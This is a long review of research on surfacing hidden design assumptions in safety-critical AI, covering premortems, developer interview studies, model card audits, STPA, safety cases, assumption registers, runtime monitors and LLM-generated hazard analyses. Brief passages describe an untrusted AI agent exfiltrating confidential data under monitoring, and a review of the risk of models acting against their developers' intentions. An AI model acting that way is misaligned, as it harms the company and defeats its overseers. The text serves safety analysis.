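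Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) measured confidence instead. They asked 178 university students to evaluate a plan for a campus-style lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five methods. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop among 53 students who evaluated a response to a university security breach. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and neither result shows that anyone found a real flaw.

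In the most relevant test, Gallop and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to identify the risks of adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Some teams held a premortem and others brainstormed. A panel of senior academics, who did not know which method a team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility.

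The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both. They were also better at finding risks that the people on the real project had missed, which the researchers knew from the historical case behind the scenario. This is a much better measure than confidence or a count of reasons, because events had shown that those risks were real. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a thesis on the same comparison, Gallop reports that the premortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests. The 101 participants can have formed only about 20 teams, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

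In one field experiment, teams drawn from 52 army cadets carried out six short exercises. Half of the plans went through a premortem and the rest through a standard military check. After a premortem, teams committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach, without needing more time.

The exercise may also encourage excuses. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made them less overconfident, but they blamed the failure more on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and were no more likely to act to improve their results. Outside causes are still worth listing for a design team, because many design assumptions concern people and conditions that the designers don't control. "The pilots reacted too slowly" would have been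 a useful entry on a list at Boeing if somebody had treated it as a reason to test the assumption about pilots rather than as the pilots' fault.

### Separate lists or a joint discussion

Unlike ordinary brainstorming, a premortem asks people to imagine failure and has them write individually first. Gallop's comparison cannot separate the effects of these two differences, but older research suggests that writing individually may account for a good part of the result. Keysor and colleagues cite a 1991 meta-analysis which found that people brainstorming as a group produce fewer unique ideas than people brainstorming individually. In their own second experiment, 43 students did a premortem either alone or with group discussion, and the effect on confidence did not differ significantly between the two conditions. The sample was small, and the researchers did not count the reasons students gave.

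On this evidence, a sensible procedure would have the engineer, the specialist and the nurse each list the hazards they see before they meet, and would keep every item until somebody has checked it. This takes little effort and does not depend on anyone's willingness to interrupt. The team still needs discussion to find hazards that no one member knows enough to identify. For example, the engineer may know that the alarm reads only from the electronic record, and the nurse may know that staff enter readings late, but neither would realize alone that the alarm will be delayed.

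### The comparison still to be made

None of these experiments compared how many hazards mixed and single-profession teams found in the same safety-critical AI system. Stasser and Titus varied who held which facts, but all their participants were students. Gallop varied the method but not the mix of professions. Wallrich and colleagues compared teams of different composition, but on outcomes other than hazards. The railway software study by Littlewood and colleagues came close, but it combined the results of people who had worked alone.

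A direct test could be small if the effect is large. In the earlier worked example, the mixed pair led the two engineers by 18 percentage points. If teams of the same kind typically differ from their average by 15 percentage points, researchers would need about a dozen teams of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point gap. For the same chance of detecting a 5-point gap, they would need about 140 of each.

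The researchers should also compare separate lists with joint discussion, and record which hazards a team raised and then dropped. Otherwise, a poor result for the mixed teams could mean either that the nurse saw nothing new or that the engineers rejected what the nurse saw. Deciding which hazards are real is harder. Gallop used a past project whose outcome was known. A hospital alarm with several years of records could serve the same purpose, as long as the participants had not read about it.

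## Interviews and document studies: how AI developers work in practice

Researchers can study how developers work by interviewing them and reading the documents they publish. These studies are good for showing how an assumption fails to reach the people who need to check it, and how often developers complain about this. They cannot establish how many accidents result, because developers often never learn what happened to the people their system affected, and the studies do not count the projects that turned out well despite the same habits.

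### Requirements, data and integration

For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021), Nahar, Lewis and two colleagues interviewed 45 people who worked on products containing a machine learning model. They came from 28 organisations, ranging from start-ups to large technology companies. About half were mainly data scientists or other machine learning staff, nine were software engineers, and only two were domain experts. The study therefore describes the gap between developers and domain experts almost entirely from the developers' side.

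In many of these organisations, one team trained the model and another built the product around it. The teams had most trouble agreeing on requirements, obtaining training data, and fitting the model into the product.

Thirteen organisations built the model first and designed a product around it later. Their model teams often received some data and an instruction to predict something accurately, with no further context. One data scientist said there isn't always "an actual spec of exactly what data they have". Another thirteen organisations started from a product and added a model. Their product teams sometimes made promises without asking the data scientists. One project manager wanted to claim that the model would produce no false positives. Model teams in these organisations could also lack clear instructions. One team could not tell where its model would be used (in automated driving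 terms, it had no operational design domain), so it could not decide which data were relevant.

Teams that built models rarely received requirements about anything except accuracy and data security. A team building a sepsis alarm with only those requirements would have no reason to ask how soon a nurse sees an alert.

The remaining two organisations developed the model and product in parallel and reported fewer problems. An interviewee at one of them said data scientists had joined the negotiations and ruled out unrealistic requirements early. Two organisations are too few to show that this arrangement works better.

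Training data caused the most complaints. Model builders usually had not collected the data and did not fully understand them, and the documentation was almost never enough. One data scientist, who had once received a spreadsheet with 50 rows to build a model from, wanted a week or two with somebody who knew the data, because without constant contact "you misinterpreted some things and you build on it". Data from other teams in the same company could also change without notice, because those teams had never agreed to keep them stable.

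Model teams that hired an outside company to collect or label data had more power to set terms, but they often explained what they wanted in conversation instead of writing it down. When one team gave several labelling companies the same unclear specification, the companies' labels differed widely. Each company had presumably filled the gaps with its own assumptions, and a model trained on its labels would have learned those assumptions.

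The teams discovered some misunderstandings only when they put the model into the product. At one organisation, the two teams had different assumptions about what inputs the model would receive, and they found this out only after a lot of back and forth late in the project. Ordinary words also caused misunderstandings. Data scientists use "performance" to mean how often a model is right, while many software engineers take it to mean how fast it responds.

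Often nobody was responsible for testing the whole product. Several model teams considered their work finished once the model was accurate, and at several organisations the product team had no plan for testing the complete system either. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any data from their products in use. Assumptions about users are the most likely to go untested, because an accuracy test on stored data involves no users.

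Ten interviewees commented on a draft of the study and broadly agreed with it. However, Nahar and Lewis did not select people for their work on safety-critical systems. At several organisations they interviewed only one person, whose account of any dispute between teams may be one-sided.

### Data problems that surface years later

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) found similar problems among developers in higher-risk fields. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, they interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa, whose projects included cancer diagnosis, landslide detection and road safety. They use the term "data cascade" for an early problem with data that compounds and does damage later. They found that 92% of the practitioners had experienced at least one, and 45% had experienced two or more in a single project.

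| What set off the cascade | Share of practitioners | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changes and mess in the physical world | 54.7% | A traffic camera moves slightly, and the system fails to detect violations |
| Too little knowledge of the field | 43.4% | A model predicts poaching in the wrong places |
| Conflicting incentives | 32.1% | Busy doctors end recordings too early for the model to use |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | A medical robotics team loses four months of data |

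Cascades from the physical world took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after the system was in use. Many involved an assumption that seems too obvious to write down, such as that the camera won't move or that its lens is clean. For example, models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed when the images had small specks of dust. A technician who services such cameras would know how often dust gets into the images.

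Poor documentation was the least common of the four causes. This suggests that better record-keeping alone would prevent only some of these problems, because a team can record only what someone on it knows or thinks to ask. The causes partly overlap, however, as developers who lacked knowledge of the field also tended to assume, without checking, that their data were reliable and representative.

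A team in India deployed a model to predict where poachers would strike, and patrollers objected that the locations were wrong. When the developers worked with the patrollers, they learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. There were already too few patrollers, so following the model could have concentrated them in some places and left others open to poachers. The patrollers could have corrected the developers' assumption about the data before deployment, but the developers learned what they knew only afterward.

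These percentages are the shares of interviewees who described a problem when asked about data quality, not failure rates for AI projects. The true frequency of problems could be lower, because people who have had trouble may be more willing to talk about it, or higher, because developers never notice some problems.

### Domain experts as a source of data

Several practitioners interviewed by Sambasivan and colleagues worked with domain experts, but mostly to collect data or to find out why a model was failing. The developers often decided on their own which records to discard, correct or merge. A domain expert in this position can supply thousands of examples without being told what the designers have assumed.

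The arrangement can also strain relations between developers and domain experts. In *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (2022), Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan report on 68 interviews with developers of AI for places with few resources. The developers tended to treat experts such as farmers and radiologists as data collectors who perform standard, repeatable tasks. They blamed poor data on the experts being lazy, corrupt or unwilling to follow instructions, and tried to discipline them.

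The earlier interviews suggest a simpler explanation for some of the bad data, which is that health workers had little reason to enter it carefully. A founder of a health start-up described an Indian community health worker who collected good data at first but lost interest because the pay was 3,000 rupees a month either way. In another project, data quality improved after field staff received immediate feedback on it. If developers had asked the health workers at the start, they might have learned that careful data entry was unpaid extra work.

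*What Makes An Expert?*, a review of 112 publications that describe machine learning systems and refer to experts or expertise, found that researchers often did not define expertise. They tended to use experts for tasks such as labelling data, which draw mainly on textbook knowledge. Labelling would not reveal what a ward nurse learns on the job, such as the fact that staff enter readings late.

*Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), however, describes data scientists in health care and education who said they worked with clinicians and teachers to refine what a model should predict and to judge whether the definition made sense. A clinician who helps decide what counts as sepsis has far more influence than one who labels records using someone else's definition. But this study, too, interviewed only data scientists, and the clinicians might describe the collaboration differently.

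Neglecting experts' needs can also cause problems once a tool is in use. Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, concludes that experts often either rely too much on AI tools that fit their work badly or refuse to use them. Simkute recommends ongoing collaboration between experts and developers.

### Specialists who rarely meet the developers

Uber's self-driving group lacked staff with a background in safety management. *Managing Human Factors in Automated Vehicle Development* (Muhammad, Knauss and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with ten human factors experts and engineers at several Swedish automotive companies. These companies had human factors experts, but most interviewees said that the experts and the developers of automated driving seldom or never spoke directly. One expert said this happened "very rarely, unfortunately", and described going through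 the developers' group leader instead.

Companies mainly used human factors knowledge for displays and controls. *Requirements Strategy for Managing Human Factors in Automated Vehicle Development* (2024), a second study from the group, notes that the teams designing functions like lane keeping and collision avoidance usually have no human factors expert. These functions also depend on assumptions about people. If a car brakes when its driver sees no danger, the driver may stop trusting the system.

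One company tried to put an interface expert in every team but did not have enough of them. Development cycles of a few weeks also left little room for proper studies with drivers, which take time and money. Specialists who served many teams from outside were less visible, and developers could more easily leave them out.

Making someone responsible for human factors seems to help. The second study drew on interviews with 13 professionals at 12 companies. Most thought that clear ownership of human factors requirements had a positive effect, and the rest were neutral. One company had hired a product owner, the person who sets a team's priorities, who spent half the time on user experience design. The team then specified its human factors requirements itself. Interviewees were more divided on whether people in such influential roles need to have the expertise themselves, and two rejected the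 idea. Because all 13 knew about human factors and had some reason to favour it, their doubts are more informative than their support.

Even a team that includes all the relevant professions can be organized in a way that keeps its members from sharing what they know. *On the Interaction between Software Engineers and Data Scientists* (Busquim, Villamizar and colleagues, 2024) studied a project in Rio de Janeiro that helps people settle legal disputes out of court. The team included domain experts, designers, software engineers and data scientists, who all attended meetings about the rules the system had to follow. But the six engineers and two data scientists worked in separate groups, each with its own plans and daily meetings. Neither group always knew what the other was doing, and they discovered errors late. In the follow-up study, *Towards Effective Collaboration between Software Engineers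 and Data Scientists* (2024), engineers said that knowing what the model's data fields meant could have prevented some errors.

Four interviews about one project cannot show how often mixed teams fail in this way, but the failure resembles those in the hidden profile experiments.

### When no one owns the whole chain

Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) conducted the most recent of these interview studies, *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, between April and June 2026. They interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations, and nine of the practitioners worked on cars and other safety-critical AI. Individual teams were responsible for a data source, a model or a check, but no one was responsible for the chain that connected them, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct.

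One company, for example, collected data from sensors inside vehicles to learn about crashes, but the most violent crashes destroy the recording equipment. The product owner said that the team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack the most important 10%, which account for 95% of fatal accidents. The hidden assumption is that recorded crashes resemble crashes in general. Collecting another 10,000 records in the same way would make the data set look more convincing without filling the gap. Someone who had examined wrecked cars would be well placed to notice this problem.

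Design assumptions can be harder to locate in some newer driving systems, which use one model for the whole process from camera image to steering. In a modular design, separate components detect objects, plan a route and control the car, and engineers can check what each one requires from the others. When a car with a single model does something wrong, engineers may have to run experiments to find out whether the image, the training data or the model was responsible.

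Some teams now use models to check training data, because there is too much for people to inspect. One engineer trained a model on labelled road scenes, then looked for scenes where the labels differed sharply from its predictions. This method finds many labelling mistakes, but the model learned from the same kind of labels, so it tends to miss mistakes that are common in them. Separately written programs have a similar weakness.

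### What model cards leave out

Developers who share a model usually publish it with a model card, a short document that describes what the model is for, how they tested it and where it may fail. The card would be a natural place to state design assumptions. Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models, provides a template with sections for intended use, unsuitable uses, and risks and limitations.

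Four audits of model cards on the site have findings that differ widely. In the most thorough, *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025), four people examined every card for 500 sentiment analysis models, which classify text as positive, negative or neutral. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) searched for safety-related words in the cards of the 500 most downloaded general-purpose models as of January 2026. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) and *Learning From the Best* (2026) covered smaller samples.

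| Audit | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 sentiment analysis models | 85% lacked a description of direct use, 96% risks and limitations, and 99% unsuitable uses |
| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 varied models | About 60% covered unsuitable uses; many mentioned limitations, but few in depth |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded general-purpose models | 99.6% had a card, 75.2% had safety information and 21.2% had a policy on acceptable use |
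| *Learning From the Best* | 18 popular models | 12 had content on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse |

Part of the difference comes from the choice of models. The 100 most downloaded sentiment models account for over 99.99% of downloads in their category, so most of the 500 cards belong to models that hardly anybody uses. The method also matters, because a keyword search counts any mention of a risk, however vague. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often consist of general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", with no account of how anyone tested the model or what went wrong. A hospital could not use such a warning to decide whether a model suits its patients.

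The amount of safety information in model cards seems to depend more on the developer's habits than on how many people use the model. Cards from Meta and Google contained more safety-related terms than those for Alibaba's Qwen models, while download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation.

Model cards are mostly voluntary, and few of these models are finished safety-critical products. The audits show what developers choose to write, which may differ from what manufacturers submit where the law requires documentation.

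### The cost of writing things down

One interviewee in Muhammad and colleagues' second study said that developers see documentation as extra work and are reluctant to take it on. Two said that traceability, the practice of linking each requirement to its origin and to the code that fulfils it, was useful for reporting but not for development. If they are right about their companies, an inspector may learn very little from a complete set of links about whether anybody used them.

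A finished document can also be wrong. Kadasi and colleagues found that about 88% of developers overstated their models' performance on their model cards. People may also misunderstand a clear explanation. One of Nahar and Lewis's interviewees gave data collectors an overview of the project but said they still "can't always catch it".

Other developers value documents that help them do their work. Eight of the people Nahar and Lewis interviewed said that more formal requirements documents helped teams understand each other. In discussions with Busquim and Lima, seven experienced practitioners gave examples of how concise documentation and clear responsibilities could improve collaboration. These are opinions, and neither study measured whether better-documented projects had fewer errors.

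The most useful field notes may be very ordinary. Two American aquaculture developers had a rare chance to collect data in a Nordic ocean, so they planned the collection and kept detailed notes. When they later had to diagnose a problem in the data, a note of when the team had stopped for lunch let them save a large part of the data set.

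## Trials of methods for finding and tracking assumptions

Because nobody can know which field note will matter, safety engineers have developed methods that give a team questions to ask, a place to record the answers and something to monitor once the system is in use. In most published trials, one group applies one method to one system and reports what it found. Such a trial shows that people can use the method and that it produces findings. To show that the method works better than an ordinary meeting, researchers would have to analyse the same system both ways.

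### The four steps of STPA

STPA, the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which can be a person, an organisation or a program, gives commands based on a picture of whatever it controls, and feedback keeps that picture up to date. If the feedback is late or missing, the controller can give a dangerous command even though nothing has broken. A team analysing the invented sepsis alarm would take four steps:

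1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that can lead to them. The loss is a patient's death or injury from late treatment. The hazard is that a patient with signs of sepsis is on the ward and no clinician is assessing them.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. The alarm alerts the nurse, the nurse examines the patient, and the nurse's readings reach the alarm through the electronic record.
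3. Take each command and ask when it would lead to the hazard.
4. Ask what could cause each unsafe command, and why a correct command might have no effect. The answers are called loss scenarios, and the team turns them into safety requirements.

In the third step, the team checks every command against the same four possibilities. For the alert to the nurse, they might give these results:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
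|---|---|
| Not given | The patient has signs of sepsis, but the alarm sends nothing |
| Given | An alert about a healthy patient takes the nurse away from a sick one |
| Given at the wrong time | The alert comes an hour late because the readings were on paper |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The alert vanishes when the nurse opens it, before anyone has gone to the bedside |

The assumption that a nurse sees an alert within ten minutes comes up in the fourth step, when the team asks why a patient might still not be assessed after a correct and timely alert. The ward nurse can explain, for example, that a nurse wearing gloves and a gown in an infectious patient's room cannot easily take out a phone. A team of only engineers would ask the same question, but they might write "nurse does not respond", propose more training and move on.

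### STPA applied to AI

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems to see what they would have to change.

| System | Who supplied the information |
|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies, in the Netherlands | One meeting with the model's developer and data scientist, plus a published paper |
| Automated insulin doses for people with diabetes, in Canada | Monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months |
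| Image generators that artists use for storyboards | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people, including developers and artists |

The lead author did each analysis, and the two co-authors reviewed it. The paper lists no nurse or doctor among the people who supplied information about the sepsis system, though the lead author later checked the hazards with subject-matter experts.

The analysis of the sepsis system still produced findings about clinicians. One hazard was that a doctor who misunderstands an alert, or trusts it too much, makes a wrong diagnosis. A test of the model alone could show acceptable accuracy and miss this hazard. The diagram also raised the question of whether doctors are allowed to ignore the alert. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the software effectively controls the doctor, even if everyone calls it an advisory tool. A common scenario across the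 projects was missing feedback between teams, such as when developers train a model on data that another group collected years earlier.

The four steps carried over to AI with some changes. Rismani and colleagues counted losses such as privacy and creativity as well as injury. They drew each system's boundaries around its development and use, because developers control the data and design but not exactly what a model learns. They allowed the same component to be a controller in one situation and controlled in another. They also added loss scenarios in which retraining or wider use makes an earlier safeguard inadequate.

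The researchers acknowledge that the result depends on who does the analysis, and suggest that several analysts, chosen for their differences, compare their lists. They did not test this suggestion or compare STPA with another method on the same systems.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) proposes STPA for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Their published safety frameworks mention workshops, expert forecasts and internal discussions but no systematic way of searching for hazards. Mylius's example is a company that uses an AI agent for internal research but does not fully trust it, and has other models and human auditors check its work. The analysis starts from a list of 18 hazards and follows one of them, the agent sending confidential data outside the company. The unsafe actions it identifies include staff shutting the agent down too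 late and an auditor approving harmful work.

Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. This is plausible, but the evidence is a worked example, without a comparison to a second team analysing the same company without STPA.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) describe a smaller method that concentrates on assumptions about users in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*. The analyst finds every point where information passes between a person and an AI system, and asks whether the person will use it as the designer intended. The paper presents no trial, only an invented example in which software recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller who cannot understand the recommendation in time. The controller may start ignoring the software or following it blindly, and each response needs a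 different remedy.

### Comparisons with other methods

Leveson and Thomas, the leading advocates of STPA, report in their handbook that in comparisons with older hazard analysis methods, STPA found everything those methods found and more. Their summary gives no figures for AI.

The evidence on machine learning is thin. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems that learn, and 29 of them modelled only the system in operation. Such an analysis could easily miss an assumption that entered with the training data. The researchers therefore extended STPA to cover data collection and training, and compared their diagram with one from a published STPA of an automatic braking system. Theirs included more commands, so they reason that an analyst may find more hazards. However, they compared only the diagrams, and an analyst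 with a bigger diagram might also run out of time before reaching the important part.

Mylius cites a pilot at Google that comes closer to measuring a benefit. Two engineers applied STPA part-time for five months to the reliability of an online service. They found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is stronger evidence than a count of hazards because the incidents actually happened. But the estimate is retrospective, and another method might have found the same defects.

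Researchers are unlikely to measure the effect on accidents directly. Suppose that systems analysed with one method average one accident per 100 years of operation, and that a better method halves that rate. Researchers would need to observe nearly 70 accidents, over about 9,000 years of combined operation, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would be feasible for a device used in thousands of hospitals, but only if the manufacturers agreed to use different methods and share their records. A more realistic test is to count the known hazards that a team finds or misses, as Gallop did with the torpedo project.

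### Doubts in a safety case

A hazard analysis lists what could go wrong with a system, and a safety case explains why the system is safe enough despite those hazards. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a safety case as claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the evidence to the claims.

Suppose the claim in the sepsis alarm's safety case is that a clinician assesses the patient within half an hour. The argument is that the alert arrives in one minute, a nurse sees it within another 10, and the nurse reaches the patient within another 15, for a total of 26 minutes. The evidence is a set of timings from two wards. The argument also depends on the assumption that nurses on other wards are as quick. If they take 15 minutes to see an alert, the total is 31 minutes and the claim is false.

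The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have developed Assurance 2.0, a stricter form of safety case in which reviewers write their doubts, called defeaters, into the argument. A reviewer can argue that a claim is false, for instance by citing the English hospital where staff took 154 minutes on average to acknowledge an alert. A reviewer can also argue that the evidence does not support the claim, for instance because the nurses knew that somebody was timing them.

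The team must then answer the doubt with new evidence (such as phone-system timings that nurses did not know about in advance), weaken the claim, change the design, or accept the doubt as a remaining risk and explain why. Both the doubt and the team's response stay in the document, so later readers can see that somebody raised the problem and judge whether the response is still good.

This works only if somebody thinks of the doubt. At Boeing, "the test left out the other alerts" would have been an excellent defeater.

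Lee and colleagues describe a reason to doubt the safety cases for many AI products. A company may build its system on a model from another supplier, who can update the model without notice. After an update, the test results in the safety case apply to a version that is no longer in use. In older engineering, a team could usually assume that an approved design stayed the same until somebody deliberately changed it.

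Some doubts about a learned component have no good answer because nobody can produce strong evidence about it. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) summarises Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to let the rest of the system compensate in such cases. One option is a simpler, well-tested guard that checks the component while it runs. In the alarm example, nurses could keep making their scheduled checks on every patient even when the phone is silent.

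An outside reviewer can also accept a conclusion mainly for different reasons. In October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published a review of the AI developer Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed a different section of an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk from models automating research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low.

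The October disagreement matters in practice even though both sides said "low". If safety depends on safeguards, the company should watch for failures in them. If it depends on the models' limited ability, the safety argument stops holding as the models improve, so the company should watch for new abilities and have a better argument ready before they appear.

### An assumption register

A safety case can run to hundreds of pages, so a team also needs a short list of the assumptions it has to keep checking. In an assumption register, every entry has an owner, evidence, a warning sign and a planned response. Two completed rows for the sepsis alarm could look like this, with invented figures:

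| | Nurses' response | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | On any general ward, day or night, a nurse sees an alert within ten minutes | The model works as well on these wards as on the records used to test it, where it missed 20% of sepsis cases |
| Owner | Senior nurse for the general wards | Hospital's head of clinical data |
| Evidence | 300 timed alerts on six wards, a third of them at night; nurses opened 94% in time | Test on last year's records from the same wards |
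| Warning sign in service | On any ward, nurses open fewer than 90% of a week's alerts in time | In any quarter, the alarm misses at least 8 of about 25 sepsis cases |
| Response | Within two days, the owner finds out why and assigns a second person to receive alerts | Within a week, the owner reviews the missed cases and decides whether to suspend the alarm |

The owner of an assumption should be able to check whether it still holds and have the authority to act if it does not. A programmer who owned the entry about nurses could see the response times but could not change the staffing. The evidence must also include the test conditions, such as how many of the alerts came at night.

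The warning sign for patients is much slower than the one for nurses. The phone system records when a nurse opens an alert, but a missed case produces no alert, so somebody has to look for it in patients' records afterwards. There are also few cases to count. If sepsis complicates one in 200 stays, a hospital with 20,000 stays a year has about 25 cases a quarter. If the alarm still missed 20% of them, chance alone would trigger the warning about once every nine quarters. If the miss rate had doubled to 40%, the warning would appear within the first quarter about 85% of the time. A lower threshold would catch the change more reliably but cause more false warnings.

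*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and similar machines, recommends recording much the same things for each condition a team monitors: the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the person or body responsible. It adds that monitors can also fail, for example because of stale information or too many alerts. If the phone system stopped recording unopened alerts, the nurses' row would show no problem even if nurses were leaving alerts unopened.

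### Monitoring assumptions in service

A team that monitors an assumption can learn of a problem before it causes harm. Engineers working on automated vehicles use safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in a safety case still hold on the road. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes this as adding observations of the real world to a safety case that engineers based on the world as they imagined it.

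One small experiment shows why the timing matters. In *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016) simulated a delivery robot that must never be moving when it collides with something. They first used software that explores every possible behaviour of a model to check that the robot always stops in time if no obstacle moves faster than a set speed. In the simulation, they set this assumed maximum at 0.2 metres per second and then sent faster obstacles towards the robot. A monitor compared each obstacle's speed with the assumed maximum, and the robot began to brake when the monitor detected a faster obstacle within a certain radius.

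The robot normally starts braking when its distance from an obstacle shrinks to the sum of its own braking distance, the distance the obstacle could cover while the robot stops, and a small buffer. If the robot needs two seconds and half a metre to stop, an obstacle moving at the assumed speed covers 0.4 metres in that time, so the robot starts braking at 0.9 metres plus the buffer. An obstacle moving at 0.5 metres per second covers a full metre, so the robot needs 1.5 metres. A monitor that detects the false assumption and reacts at two metres prevents the collision, but one that reacts at one metre may be too late.

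With a suitable radius, the monitor kept the robot safe in some conditions that broke its design assumption. Collisions still happened when the obstacle was too fast or the radius was too small. The experiment was a simulation with one robot, one moving obstacle and one assumption, which the designers knew beforehand would fail. Păsăreanu and colleagues' taxiway monitor went further in one respect, because an algorithm computed its assumption.

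A response within two days would be far too slow for a patient whose alert nobody has opened, so the hospital also needs an immediate response, such as calling the senior nurse after ten minutes. The weekly figure is for checking whether the assumption behind the design is still true.

When a monitor finds that an assumption has been violated, someone has to work out how this affects the safety case. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes linking each monitor to the parts of the argument that depend on its assumption, so that engineers can recheck only those parts. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that monitors usually report whether an assumption is violated without estimating how much the violation changes the probability of failure, and that it can be uncertain which conditions apply, such as whether it is raining. If a hospital's nurses opened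 89% of alerts in time, a monitor could show that the rate had fallen below the hospital's threshold, but staff would still have to work out whether patients were in much more danger than at 91%.

### Hazard analyses written by AI

A language model can work through STPA's repetitive questions in minutes, so it might make the method practical for teams that would otherwise skip it. The early measurements are now mainly of historical interest because the models tested were much weaker than current ones.

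In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked an early version of ChatGPT 78 STPA questions about a water heater. They reviewed the answers themselves and found something correct and useful in 64% and something incorrect in 59%. Performance declined as the heater became more complicated, with five of the six answers about the simplest design containing something useful, compared with 25 of 44 about the most complex. In one answer, ChatGPT said that the valve letting water into the tank does not affect the temperature, although incoming water can cool the tank.

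The researchers suggest that even wrong answers can help by revealing unstated assumptions in the description of a system. The description can also limit which dangers ChatGPT identifies. The researchers told it that the only dangerous event was water above 90 degrees, but in preliminary trials without that restriction, it mentioned other dangers, such as the tank freezing.

In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's safety analyses of car braking and electricity management with analyses published by human experts. ChatGPT was inadequate by itself, but people working with it through repeated exchanges could produce better results than the experts alone. Published analyses are convenient for comparison but perhaps easy to improve on, since the experts may have left out findings to save space.

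*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) used a more recent model, GPT-4o, to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. The model generated 1,159 possible hazards for less than two dollars. A person would need over 19 hours to read them at one minute each. The researchers then used the model to merge them into 50. They say they would not otherwise have anticipated some of these, such as sending hikers into ecologically sensitive areas. Others, such as poor personalisation, would not injure anyone. The researchers do not report how many of the 50 were real problems or how many real problems were missing.

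The largest recent test, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found an important weakness. It collected 3,000 cases from car manufacturers' hazard analyses and tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 1,000 of them. In every case, the car produces drive force that nobody requested, while the traffic, weather and speed vary between cases. The models had to describe the danger and then rate how often the situation occurs, how severe the injuries could be and how easily the people involved could avoid them. A standard table converts these three ratings into a safety level, which determines how strict the requirements are.

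The models were good at identifying who was in danger. Their descriptions sounded plausible, but the best score for matching the experts' chain of events was only 0.2 out of 1. They did poorly on the ratings:

| Rating | Best score of any model (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Severity of injuries | 0.514 |
| How often the situation occurs | 0.318 |
| How easily people can avoid harm | 0.216 |
| Resulting safety level | 0.261 |

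These scores give rare categories the same weight as common ones, so even a model that gets the ordinary cases right scores low. By simple accuracy, the best model chose the correct safety level 53% of the time. Asking models to write out their reasoning mostly made the ratings worse. The share of dangerous cases they rated as needing no special safety requirements rose from 15% to 41%.

The models scored lowest on what drivers and bystanders can do, the kind of assumption that failed at Boeing and Uber. The "correct" answers are only experts' judgements about drivers. Two reviewers agreed about 90% of the time before a third settled their differences. Wu and colleagues tested the models without engineers, so they could not show whether an engineer using a model would do better or worse than an engineer alone.

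Tools built around a model can also cause errors. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI hazard analysis tool and identifies hazards such as releasing a report with unresolved errors or a tampered system description influencing the whole analysis.

### How an AI draft can narrow the search

Even a mostly correct draft could do harm if it discourages people from looking for what it leaves out. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, builds a mathematical model of this effect. It starts by dividing competence in safety engineering into five dimensions:

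- domain knowledge, or how the system works and fails
- knowledge of safety standards
- operational experience of how such systems fail in practice
- understanding of context, such as who the users are
- judgement about how likely and how serious a problem is

Siddique argues that AI is strongest on standards and documentation and weaker on experience, context and judgement, which people develop by seeing how their predictions turn out. For a robot that helps old people at home, an AI draft might cover collisions and mechanical faults but omit what happens when a user with dementia does not understand a warning. An engineer who starts from that draft may think mainly about collisions and faults.

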